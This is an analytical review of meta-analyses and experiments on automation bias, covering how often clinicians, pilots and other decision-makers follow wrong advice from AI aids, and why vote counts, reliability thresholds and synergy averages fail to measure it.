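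Clinicians overrode at least some of the software's recommendations in 26 of the 27 studies that reported how well the software performed alone. The remaining study was unclear on this point. Clinicians who override some recommendations may still accept many of the wrong ones.

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, set out to review automation bias itself. They looked for quantitative experiments on automation bias or over-reliance, published in peer-reviewed journals between January 2015 and April 2025, and kept 35. They searched four databases for a term such as "automation bias" or "over-reliance" combined with terms for AI, and in three of them also required the word "professional". PubMed, the main medical database, returned 31 papers, of which they kept three. They also added studies from reference lists and their own files, so another team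 couldn't reproduce the full set by repeating the search.

Romeo and Conti asked what causes automation bias, whether it occurs with other biases, whether explanations or knowledge of AI reduce it, and whether it varies between individuals. They didn't ask how large it is. The experiments would also have been hard to average because they used different measures. The most common was agreement with wrong recommendations, but some researchers counted how often people switched to the AI's answer. Others used the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their own estimate towards the one they receive.

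Even results that look comparable can have unclear baselines. Bond and colleagues (2018) had 30 physicians read ECGs with no automated diagnosis, with one that was wrong half the time, or with several. Romeo and Conti report that incorrect diagnoses reduced accuracy from 84.9% to 41.7% among cardiology fellows and from 86.4% to 27.4% among other physicians. They don't say whether the higher figure in each pair comes from unaided readings or from readings with a correct diagnosis. If it comes from readings with a correct diagnosis, the drops of 43 and 59 points include the benefit of correct advice as well as the harm from incorrect advice.

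The review's total of 19,774 participants makes the evidence look broader than it is. Romeo and Conti list the number of participants in each study, and the table groups these numbers by field.

| Field | Studies | Participants | Participants in the largest study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthcare | 11 | 1,010 | 265 |
| Defence | 6 | 9,417 | 9,000 |
| General decision tasks | 4 | 2,229 | 1,435 |
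| Public administration | 3 | 3,218 | 2,854 |
| Finance | 3 | 509 | 319 |
| Personnel selection | 2 | 1,496 | 1,403 |
| Mental healthcare | 2 | 334 | 220 |
| Mixed fields, nutrition and education | 4 | 1,561 | 720 |

Nearly half of the participants were in one study, in which Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked people to classify aircraft with advice from an AI. Almost a third of the studies were in healthcare, but these had only 5% of the participants, with a median of 41 per study. An average weighted by number of participants would therefore depend heavily on the aircraft study, while one that weighted every study equally would lean towards small groups of clinicians.

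### Agreement and exceptions by field

In aviation, the students Skitka tested and the pilots Mosier tested both missed many events that the automation didn't announce, and the students also followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions. Bengio and colleagues summarize the older research on aviation and monitoring as showing both kinds of error, but the automation in that research didn't use AI. None of the 35 studies that Romeo and Conti reviewed is classed as aviation, and the closest are defence experiments on managing uncrewed vehicles.

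Most of the healthcare results show wrong advice lowering accuracy, including in reading ECGs, mammograms and brain scans and in writing prescriptions. Experience reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists were 82.3% accurate with correct suggestions and 45.5% accurate with wrong ones. For moderately experienced radiologists, the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%.

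Clinicians can follow advice without trusting it. Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians diagnostic advice on chest X-rays and told them it came from either an AI or a human. The radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when told it came from an AI, but relied on it anyway. Doctors' scepticism about AI in surveys is therefore weak evidence that it won't mislead them.

In healthcare, too, Goddard's review included several experiments in which software that marked medical images caused no automation bias. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) tested AI recommendations for mental healthcare triage on 114 people and also found no evidence of automation bias. Participants tended to accept recommendations that fitted their own judgement and doubt those that didn't, which is confirmation bias.

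Studies of general computer tasks also mostly agree on the direction of the effect, but its strength varies with small changes in the task. Cao and colleagues (2023) gave 40 people either a counting task or a spatial reasoning task, and varied how long they had to decide after seeing the AI's suggestion. The suggestion influenced people more when they had less time, but they resisted it more on the spatial task, even when rushed. Across five experiments with 1,435 people, Matzen and colleagues (2024) found that participants had more trouble noticing when the AI missed a target than when it raised a false alarm, a difference that averaging omission and commission errors would hide.

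Public administration has the highest proportion of null results, and two of its three studies found no automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in which a total of 2,854 people made decisions about renewing teachers' contracts. Selten and colleagues (2023) asked 124 police officers to respond to scenarios such as a burglary or a stabbing, and gave them recommendations that agreed or disagreed with their likely view. Both teams found that people mainly followed advice that matched what they already believed.

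That result doesn't show that wrong advice is harmless. In the teacher experiments, participants were more inclined to end the contract of a low-scoring teacher with a Moroccan-sounding name than that of a Dutch teacher with a similar score. An algorithm that wrongly gave both teachers low scores would do more harm to the first. When people accept errors that fit a stereotype and reject those that don't, the average effect can be close to zero even though the effect on some groups is large.

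The baseline also matters here. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc used advice from both algorithms and humans. People who follow a machine no more than they follow a human adviser show no special deference to machines, but they might still make many more mistakes than they would with no advice.

The third public administration study did find an effect. Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked people to assess a defendant's guilt, and those who saw the AI's assessment before forming their own were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. The order may matter more than the field, since a police officer who already has a firm view of a burglary can compare the advice with it.

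Romeo and Conti are reluctant to accept the three null results. They object that these researchers didn't account for people who follow wrong advice despite saying they distrust it, as Gaube's radiologists did. They also point out that mental health practitioners tend to be averse to AI, which is a good reason not to generalize from the triage study. The first objection is weaker, because radiologists' behaviour doesn't show that police officers or people judging teachers did the same.

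Bengio and colleagues summarize the evidence across fields without giving a size. They write that the magnitude and persistence of automation bias "appear to vary by task, interface, and accountability". These reviews readily support the first two, but the role of accountability is more doubtful. Romeo and Conti cite an experiment on personnel selection in which emphasizing people's responsibility had no significant effect on how thoroughly they checked the AI. They also note that Lyell and Coiera considered accountability ineffective on its own.

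According to the international report, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. Readers could mistake this figure for a measure of automation bias, but it measures a loss of skill, which would reduce performance even if all the AI's advice were right.

### Why a count of positive studies can't give the size

When a review gives no pooled figure, readers may resort to vote counting, which means counting how many studies found automation bias and treating the proportion as a result. A study usually counts as a "yes" if its result is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a difference so large. Significance depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the effect.

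If wrong advice from one aid raised the error rate from 20% to 40%, only about three in ten experiments with 20 people per group would produce a significant result. If wrong advice from another aid raised it from 20% to 25%, nearly eight in ten experiments with 1,000 people per group would. A vote count would make the 5-point effect look much better established than the 20-point effect. Running more of the small experiments wouldn't help, because about seven in ten would still produce non-significant results.

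Counting significant results gives a tie for Goddard's four pooled studies. On the published counts, two have confidence intervals that exclude a risk ratio of 1 and two don't. Yet all four risk ratios are above 1, and their average is clearly above 1. Counting the direction of each result would have avoided the tie. If wrong advice had no effect, all four studies would show more errors with wrong advice only one time in 16. But that count would be the same whether wrong advice caused 2% more errors or twice as many.

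The same problem affects the 107 results that Vasey and colleagues collected. A study with four clinicians can easily miss a real change, so the 49 results without a clear change don't show that there was no effect. The results also aren't independent, because researchers often calculated sensitivity, specificity and overall accuracy from the same readings by the same people. Studies that reported more measures therefore added more results to the count.

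Reviewers' selection rules also affect how many of the included studies find automation bias. Lyell and Coiera kept only studies in which people using automation made errors. That rule was reasonable for comparing the tasks in which the bias occurs, but it makes the proportion of positive studies meaningless, because an experiment in which people caught every mistake wouldn't qualify. Romeo and Conti searched partly for the terms "automation bias" and "over-reliance", which researchers would have had less reason to use if they saw little harm from wrong advice and wrote mainly about the benefits of the aid.

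Romeo and Conti identify three of their 35 studies as finding no automation bias, but not all of the other 32 are evidence of it. In several of them, every participant had help from an AI, and the researchers compared types of explanation or different orders of presenting advice. Such experiments can show that one design leads to fewer errors than another, but measuring how many errors the AI added would require a group working without it.

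## Meta-analyses of people working with imperfect automation

Human factors researchers have instead pooled experiments to measure how people's performance changes with the automation they use. One synthesis related performance to how often an aid is right, and a later one to how much of the task the automation takes over. Most of the 26% figure comes from ECG readings, but both syntheses cover a much wider range of tasks, including simulated flying, target detection and process control.

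### How reliable an aid must be to help

Wickens and Dixon (2007) asked how often a diagnostic aid, such as an alarm or a threat detector, must be right for people to do better with it than without it. They collected 35 comparisons between aided and unaided performance. They report 20 studies in their abstract, but Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) put the number at 16 in *Separation Management*, a re-analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

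Wickens and Dixon included a study only if people could see all the raw information the aid used and some of them worked without the aid. The aid also had to be imperfect, with a known accuracy, and people had to know that it made mistakes. These rules make the comparison fair, but they probably reduce automation bias, because people warned about mistakes have more reason to check.

Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse and 0 if the difference could be chance. (A few comparisons between several versions of an aid scored 2 or −2.) They fitted a straight line relating the scores to reliability, the share of all cases in which the aid was right. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 70% (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%). Below that point, an aid was more likely to make performance worse than better.

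Researchers still use the 70% figure to design experiments. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) treats it as the threshold at which automation becomes useful, and notes that earlier experiments on the same question used aids that were 70% to 90% reliable. In the 2024 study, a 70% reliable threat detector gave 40 correct alerts and 20 false ones in 100 trials. It gave no alert in the other 40 trials, ten of which contained a threat.

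The scores of 1, 0 and −1 say nothing about the size of a benefit, so the slope of the line has no useful unit. Rein and colleagues replaced them with Cohen's d, which is Hedges' g without the correction for small samples. They dropped the studies that lacked a usable comparison with unaided performance and added three others, which left 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Their line was:

d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

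Each 10-point rise in reliability therefore adds about 0.7 standard deviations to performance. The formula predicts a benefit of about 1.05 for an aid that is right 80% of the time and a loss of about 0.37 for one that is right 60% of the time. The predicted effect is zero at a reliability of about 65% (4.64 ÷ 7.11).

The crossing point is very uncertain, although it looks like a close replication of the 70% figure. When Rein and colleagues resampled their 34 comparisons a million times, the 95% interval ran from 39% to 72%. No aid in their data was right less than 60% of the time, so most of that interval lies below the range the experiments tested. The interval may also be too narrow, because they resampled individual comparisons, and comparisons from the same study tend to be similar. Reliability explained only 24% of the variation in benefit.

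Grouping the 34 published effects by reliability shows how loosely they fit a line.

| Reliability of the aid | Comparisons | Worse with the aid | Range of d | Average d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60–69% | 11 | 7 | −2.37 to 3.23 | −0.12 |
| 70–79% | 10 | 0 | 0.00 to 2.46 | 1.04 |
| 80–89% | 6 | 2 | −0.33 to 1.59 | 0.41 |
| 90–98% | 7 | 0 | 0.43 to 6.46 | 2.35 |

The average in the last row depends heavily on two very large effects from one visual search study. Without them, the crossing point falls to 62%.

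All nine negative effects come from two studies in which the same research group used similar simulated flying tasks. Rein and colleagues point out that the other ten studies have no crossing point, because the aid did no harm in any of them. In their table, all nine negative effects were on tasks that were not the participant's main job. In the 22 comparisons on a main or only task, performance was better with the aid in 21 and unchanged in one. On this evidence, the 70% figure applies at best to people who are monitoring one thing while mainly doing another, and not to a radiologist with a single scan to read.

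### Why reliability is a poor guide

Two aids with the same reliability can make different mistakes. In one of the two studies with negative effects, both versions of the aid were 60% reliable. One version never missed a problem but raised a false alarm 80% of the time when there was no problem. It reduced performance by more than two standard deviations on both measures. With the other version, which raised no false alarms but missed 80% of problems, performance fell by about one standard deviation on one measure and rose slightly on the other. Neither of these changes was statistically significant.

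The loss from false alarms may not be due to automation bias. People may have acted on false alerts, but they may also have wasted time checking them or learned to ignore alerts, including correct ones. Whatever the reason, performance below the no-advice baseline shows that people would have done better without the aid.

Reliability also depends on how many uneventful cases the researcher counts. One aid in the re-analysis was 95% reliable although it caught only 40% of the targets, because targets were rare and it was usually correct when it gave no alert. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with the system they wanted to evaluate, an FAA program that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are on course to come too close. The program's reliability was above the whole interval for the crossing point if they counted every pair of aircraft it correctly ignored, and below the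 whole interval if they counted none of them. None of the other measures they tried, including the hit rate and the share of alerts that were true, reliably predicted the benefit.

The break-even point varies by task, because it depends on how well people do unaided and how readily they follow the aid's mistakes. In the invented X-ray example it was 57%. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, put the break-even point at around 75%. They add that people may keep depending on an aid less reliable than that, even when they would do better to ignore it.

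The bigger limitation for measuring automation bias is that both analyses use overall performance, which can hide the effect of wrong advice. For example, Rein and colleagues estimated an effect of zero, from incomplete data, for an experiment by Skitka and colleagues. That experiment matches the flight simulator study described earlier, in which students with the aid missed far more of the events the aid did not announce than students without it.

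### How much of the task the automation does

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, and looked separately at what happens when automation works and when it fails. They divide automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, automation at these stages might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and give the drug through an infusion pump. The degree of automation is higher when the automation extends to a later stage or does more of the work within a stage.

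Because few of the experiments reported effect sizes, Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by performance, treating two conditions as tied if performance did not differ significantly between them. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between the two rankings that runs from −1 to 1. Tau does not reflect the size of the differences in performance. For example, if an experiment has three degrees of automation, and people do significantly worse with the highest than with the other two, which are tied, tau is −0.82 however much worse they do. Onnasch and colleagues averaged the taus across experiments and ran a one-sided test on each average, in the direction they expected.

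| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main task, automation working | 16 | 0.51 | less than 0.001 |
| Main task, after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Secondary task, automation working | 8 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Secondary task, after a breakdown | 3 | 0.00 | not tested |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |

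With more automation, people did better while it worked and worse when it broke down. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. The routine benefit is well supported, since 12 of the 16 experiments found it and only one found the opposite. The evidence for the loss is weaker, since only five of the nine experiments with data on breakdowns showed it clearly. An ordinary two-sided 95% interval for the loss, calculated from the published test statistic, runs from about −0.69 to 0.02, which includes zero.

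Onnasch and colleagues found that the loss became marked between the second stage and the third, when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. For the six experiments that compared automation on both sides of that boundary, they reported an average tau of 0.68 for routine performance (the published values average 0.74) and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. They inferred that people who still choose the action keep a better grasp of the situation, and recommended leaving people some part in decisions wherever taking over by hand would be a serious problem.

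Their table gives much less support for this boundary than a correlation of −0.90 suggests. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. One had a tau of −0.82 and the other −1.00, and both came from a team that included two of the meta-analysis's four authors. Without these two, the average weakens from −0.34 to −0.17 for the remaining seven experiments, which could easily be chance. Onnasch and colleagues found the boundary by searching their data after the main analysis, so although it is plausible, it needed testing on new experiments.

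The main failure measure also covers only complete breakdowns, in which the automation stopped and people had to do the task by hand. The loss therefore reflects how well people take over, not whether they follow wrong advice. Onnasch and colleagues did count omission and commission errors, but as signs of poor situation awareness (a poor grasp of what the system is doing), and they combined them with questionnaires and tests of what people knew. In that category, five experiments found a loss with more automation, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

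The meta-analysis adds evidence that automation failures can harm performance in many kinds of task, and that the harm tends to grow with the share of the work that is automated. Its ranks show which condition was worse but not by how much, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. It also compares more automation with less, so it usually doesn't isolate the effect of an aid compared with no advice.

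A newer experiment supports the trade-off in a situation closer to an omission error. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had people detect conflicts between aircraft in simulated air traffic control. When the automation failed to resolve a conflict, people who had been working with more automation were slower to step in. Such a delay could be dangerous in a control room, but it can't be converted into a percentage of conflicts missed.

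### Do professionals show the same trade-off?

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 critique, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, identifies the four experiments that used other people. In one, military personnel working on a task outside their expertise did worse with more automation, even while it was working. Another tested active-duty personnel on a futuristic task and found no effect. Airline pilots did better with more automation, but that experiment contributed no score for performance after the automation failed. The experiment with air traffic controllers found no significant effect on any of the six outcomes.

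Only one of these four groups, the controllers, has data on the main task after a breakdown. A single experiment on professionals can't establish Onnasch and colleagues' claim that participants' expertise didn't alter the trade-off. The experiment's tau of zero also doesn't show that controllers are immune, because in this method zero means only that no difference reached significance. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubted whether the ranking method could support conclusions about performance, but they objected mainly to applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex workplaces.

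Jamieson and Skraaning then tested the trade-off on professionals in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed nuclear crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale power plant simulator. More automation didn't worsen their handling of failures, and their situation awareness improved, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) is a reply co-written by three of the four people who wrote the 2014 meta-analysis. Its main objection is that the automation under study never seems to have failed. The crews had a computerized system that helped them follow procedures, and what failed was a valve in the plant, which didn't close. A working aid might well help people deal with a broken valve. To test the trade-off, the procedure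 system itself would have had to stop or recommend a wrong step.

Wickens and colleagues also objected that the experiment didn't measure routine performance and may have had too few crews to detect a difference. The situation awareness test covered which readings mattered, not their current values. The crews' own ratings did fit the trade-off, since they reported feeling more out of touch with the process as automation increased.

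The first objection is strong, and it matters even more for automation bias, which people can show only when the aid makes a mistake. But it doesn't make up for the lack of real operators in complex settings, which Jamieson and Skraaning had found in the 2014 meta-analysis. Wickens and colleagues conceded this limitation and called the analysis's application to such operators an open issue. In their rejoinder, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion. Settling the dispute would show whether more automation makes professionals worse at handling failures, but not how often they follow wrong advice.

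## Meta-analyses of people deciding with AI

Human factors researchers mostly studied alarms, autopilots and control systems. Since about 2020, computer scientists have run many experiments in which people make decisions with advice from AI, and the meta-analyses of this work are far bigger than Goddard's, which pooled four studies. Some compare how well people and AI perform together and apart. Others examine whether people prefer to deal with an AI or a human. None measures how many extra errors people make when the AI is wrong, so none directly estimates automation bias.

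### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They kept a paper only if it reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together, in enough detail to calculate an effect size. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, describing 106 experiments. Many of the experiments tested several versions of an aid or measured performance in several ways, so together they supplied 370 effect sizes. Unlike Goddard's calculation, their statistical model accounts for how results from the same experiment tend to be similar.

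In more than 95% of the combinations, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision. About 85% of the effect sizes came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options.

On the measures the researchers chose, people working with AI did better on average than people working alone (Hedges' g = 0.64). But they did worse on average than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, performed better alone (g = −0.23). Vaccaro and colleagues call this second comparison human-AI synergy.

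| Comparison | Average g | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Together, against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

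Neither of the first two averages depends on a single study. When any one effect size, experiment or paper is left out, the synergy estimate stays between −0.28 and −0.19, and the gain over people alone stays between 0.61 and 0.66. Tests for publication bias cast some doubt on the gain but not on the synergy estimate.

However, the averages are a poor guide to any particular aid because the effects vary so much. I-squared was 97.7% for synergy and 93.8% for the gain over people alone, and the table shows some of the variation. Average synergy was one standard deviation higher when people alone outperformed the AI than when the AI alone outperformed people. The difference between decision tasks and creation tasks, such as writing or making images, was also statistically significant, but the 34 results for creation tasks are too few to show that their average is above zero.

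Experiments by Cabrera and colleagues illustrate how the performance of people working with AI depends on which of the two is better alone. The experiments used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. When it was classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

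The negative average may not hold for every period. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023. However, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) again found, this time for generative AI, that people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of people or AI alone.

### How an average gain can hide a large loss

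A g of 0.64 over people working alone is good evidence that AI advice usually helps, but it isn't evidence that wrong advice is harmless. In the invented X-ray example, wrong advice misleads the clinicians, yet an aid that is right 90% of the time still raises their overall accuracy from 80% to 91.5%.

The overall change is the gain from right advice minus the loss from wrong advice, each weighted by how often it occurs:

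change = r × G − (1 − r) × L

Here r is the aid's reliability, G is the gain in accuracy when it is right (15 points, from 80% to 95%) and L is the loss when it is wrong (20 points, from 80% to 60%). At a reliability of 90%, the gain adds 13.5 points to average accuracy and the loss subtracts 2. If every clinician followed every wrong answer, accuracy in those cases would fall from 80% to zero and the loss would subtract 8 points, but the average would still rise by 5.5. Average accuracy can therefore improve even when automation bias is as large as possible.

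The break-even reliability is the value of r at which the change is zero. Setting r × G equal to (1 − r) × L gives r = L ÷ (G + L), which is 20 ÷ 35, or about 57%. The break-even point is higher when people are more susceptible to wrong advice and lower when they benefit more from right advice.

This calculation assumes that unaided clinicians would be right 80% of the time both when the aid is right and when it is wrong. That is often false, because some cases, such as faint fractures, are hard for both software and people. If the aid errs on harder cases, unaided accuracy in those cases is below 80%, and subtracting 60 from 80 overstates the harm. The subtraction understates the harm if the aid makes mistakes that people would easily have avoided.

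The three versions of the example in the table differ only in how the unaided clinicians' correct answers are split between the cases the aid gets right and those it gets wrong.

| Where the aid errs | Unaided accuracy, aid right | Unaided accuracy, aid wrong | Gain | Loss | Break-even reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On average cases | 80% | 80% | 15 | 20 | 57% |
| On harder cases | 82% | 62% | 13 | 2 | 13% |
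| On easier cases | 78% | 98% | 17 | 38 | 69% |

The overall gain is 11.5 points in every row, but the loss from wrong advice ranges from 2 points to 38. To tell these situations apart, a researcher needs to know how well people do unaided on the cases the aid got wrong. The break-even figures also assume that the difficulty of each kind of case stays the same as reliability changes, but a better or worse aid could easily change it.

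Real data show the same two opposing effects. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. It mainly compared ordinary AI advice with an alternative in which the person and the AI judge each case separately and a second person settles disagreements. But its figures also imply that, compared with no advice, AI advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 points when it was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points when it was wrong.

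The gain from correct advice and the loss from wrong advice were nearly equal, so the advice would break even if the AI were right about 49% of the time. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the advice raised overall accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

The AI's errors tended to fall on harder cases. People's own judgment was wrong and the AI was right in 21% of all cases, while the reverse was true in 13%. Since the AI was wrong in 23% of cases, people on their own were also wrong in about 43% of the cases it got wrong (10 of every 23), compared with about 27% of the cases it got right. Comparing accuracy after wrong advice with people's overall unaided accuracy would have ignored this difference and put the loss at about 18 points instead of 5.

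The 5-point loss may underestimate the harm from clearly wrong advice. In three of the ten datasets, the AI sometimes gave no definite answer, and the analysis counts those responses as wrong. Such a response is less likely to make someone abandon a right answer than clearly wrong advice is.

*The impact of AI feedback* reports a radiography experiment in which students' accuracy rose by 4.4 points overall but fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong.

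Readers usually have only the overall accuracies, which can be consistent with almost any size of bias. In the hotel review task, people and AI together were right 69% of the time. People could have reached that figure by following every one of the AI's wrong predictions and getting about 95% right of the reviews it got right, or by rejecting every wrong prediction and getting only 58% of those other reviews right. The bird task allows a tighter limit, because to reach 90% with an AI that was right 73% of the time, people must have been wrong in at most 37% of the cases that the AI got wrong.

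### Why negative synergy isn't a measure of automation bias either

The negative average for synergy means that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. Automation bias could contribute to this, but Vaccaro and colleagues mention both relying too much on AI and relying on it too little as possible reasons.

In the experiments where the AI alone outperformed people alone, too little reliance must have been the larger problem. Someone who always copies the AI's answer performs exactly as well as the AI, so synergy is zero. Accuracy falls below the AI's only if people reject right advice more often than they correct wrong advice. Average synergy in these experiments was −0.54, so on average people would have done better by always copying the AI. They may still have followed a lot of wrong advice, but automation bias can't explain why they did worse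 than the AI.

When people do better alone than the AI does, copying it would lower their performance to its level, so automation bias can make synergy negative. But synergy averaged 0.46 in these experiments, so people evidently gained more from the AI's right answers than they lost to its wrong ones, although the average doesn't measure the gain and the loss separately.

People's reluctance to change their minds can also produce much of the dependence on whether the person or the AI is better. In the ten pooled datasets, people who disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34% of the time. When their own answer was correct and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 80% of the time. For four of the datasets, these rates are approximate because they were inferred from differences between separate groups of people.

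Berger and colleagues give a simple formula for accuracy with advice, which assumes that people's errors are unrelated to the AI's. Under this formula and the rates above, a person who is right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 70% of the time are together right 80% of the time, the same as the person alone. If the person is instead right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, together they are right 75% of the time, 5 points below the AI alone. Synergy is therefore lower when the AI is more accurate than the person, even though the person is no worse at telling good advice from bad. More capable people may judge advice better, as has been suggested, but the pattern in the meta-analysis could arise even if they don't.

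### Did the experiments give people a chance to learn?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) replied to the meta-analysis in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, arguing that the experiments gave people too little opportunity to learn when to trust the AI. They went back to all 74 papers and recorded design features that help or hinder learning. The typical study had one session, no practice trials, 30 trials in the main task (the median) and no outcome feedback, so participants weren't told the right answer after each case.

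Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with outcome feedback, and these supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes. Three of the ten papers examined how people's use of the AI changed over the trials. The other seven averaged over all trials, combining early decisions with those people made after they had learned something.

Berger and colleagues then compared synergy with and without feedback. They report the strength of the evidence as Bayes factors, which in this table measure how much better the data fit a synergy different from zero than a synergy of zero. A Bayes factor of 1 means the data fit both equally well. Values between 1 and 3 are usually regarded as weak evidence for an effect, and values above 10 as strong.

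| Conditions | Effect sizes | Average synergy (g) | 95% interval | Bayes factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 | 1.4 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 | 0.9 |
| Explanations but no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 17 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 4.0 |

The evidence for a general benefit from feedback is weak. The estimated difference is 0.34, but its interval runs from −0.01 to 0.69 and the Bayes factor is only 2.4.

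The evidence that feedback makes a difference is stronger when the AI explained its answers. With explanations, synergy was 0.60 higher with feedback than without it, with an interval from 0 to 0.94 and a Bayes factor of 21. But the 24 results with both explanations and feedback come from ten papers at most, and the interval for their average includes zero. The best-supported figure in the table is the negative synergy of −0.31 for explanations without feedback. When the AI gave no explanations, the Bayes factor for a difference was 0.59, which slightly favours feedback making no difference.

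A high Bayes factor doesn't show that feedback caused the improvement, because none of the 74 papers randomly assigned people to receive feedback. Studies with feedback may also have used easier tasks or more willing participants. The results kept the same direction when the analysis accounted for each of the other study characteristics in the original meta-analysis, one at a time. This is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

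Berger, Burton and colleagues are more cautious in the published version, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026). They no longer call learning "crucial" in the title, and they state that their results are correlational. They also now claim that explanations help "mainly", rather than "only", when people get feedback.

Feedback could plausibly reduce automation bias, since people who never see the right answers are unlikely to notice which cases the aid gets wrong. But higher synergy doesn't show that people followed wrong advice less often, because they may instead have accepted correct advice more often. In three studies with data on individual trials, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to agree more with an AI that performed better than they did, provided they had useful information to learn from. Such learning raises accuracy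 but could also lead people to accept more of the AI's errors.

Experiments with feedback also aren't clearly the better guide to ordinary work. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that late or unreliable feedback makes learning harder. A radiologist may wait months to find out whether a scan showed cancer, or never find out. For such jobs, experiments without feedback may be closer to reality, even if they underestimate what people and AI could achieve under better conditions.

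### Aversion to AI

Research on attitudes to AI often finds that people resist it, which seems to contradict the idea of automation bias. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 effect sizes from experiments with 76,142 participants on how consumers respond to AI. On average, people responded less favourably to AI than to a human (Cohen's d = −0.21, 95% CI −0.29 to −0.14).

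The prediction interval is much wider, from −1.20 to 0.78. A new experiment could therefore find strong aversion to AI or a clear preference for it. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, about a third of them are above zero. The average is −0.12 in experiments from 2020 onwards, compared with −0.42 in those from 2015 to 2019.

The average effect was −0.27 when the alternative to AI was a human expert, but almost exactly zero when it was a non-expert. Most of these experiments gave people a written description of an AI instead of letting them use one, and about 85% of the effect sizes did not measure actual behaviour. *Not all AI is created equal* reports that the aversion tends to shrink as the experiments become more realistic.

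MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes another meta-analysis, in which Qin, Lu and colleagues combined 163 studies comparing preferences for AI and humans. They found that people prefer AI when they both think it is more capable than a human and see no need for the decision to be tailored to the individual. When either condition fails, people tend to prefer a human, with an average d of −0.50.

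Many experiments on automation bias plausibly meet both conditions. Someone classifying aircraft or deciding whether a video is fake has little reason to want personal treatment, and may well believe that the software is better at the task. Someone choosing between a human doctor and an AI for their own care is in a different position, so the average consumer response is weak evidence of how people behave in tasks like the first two.

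The same person can be averse to AI and still rely on it too much on the same task, because the two findings involve different comparisons. Studies of aversion compare AI with a human, whereas studies with a no-advice baseline compare wrong advice with no advice. In the X-ray example, wrong advice from the aid leads a quarter of the clinicians who were right at first to give up their answer. Suppose wrong advice from a colleague would persuade 35% of the same group. The clinicians then resist the AI more than the colleague, but the AI's wrong advice still lowers their accuracy by 20 percentage points.

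The pooled datasets in *Beyond AI advice* show that people can also be too reluctant to take advice in general while still following too much wrong advice. People adopted only about a third of the right advice they disagreed with, and they would have been more accurate if they had always copied the AI. Yet they also gave up a right answer in a fifth of the cases where the advice was wrong. Greater willingness to take advice would lead people to accept more right advice but also more wrong advice. To reduce both kinds of error, they need to get better at telling right advice from wrong.

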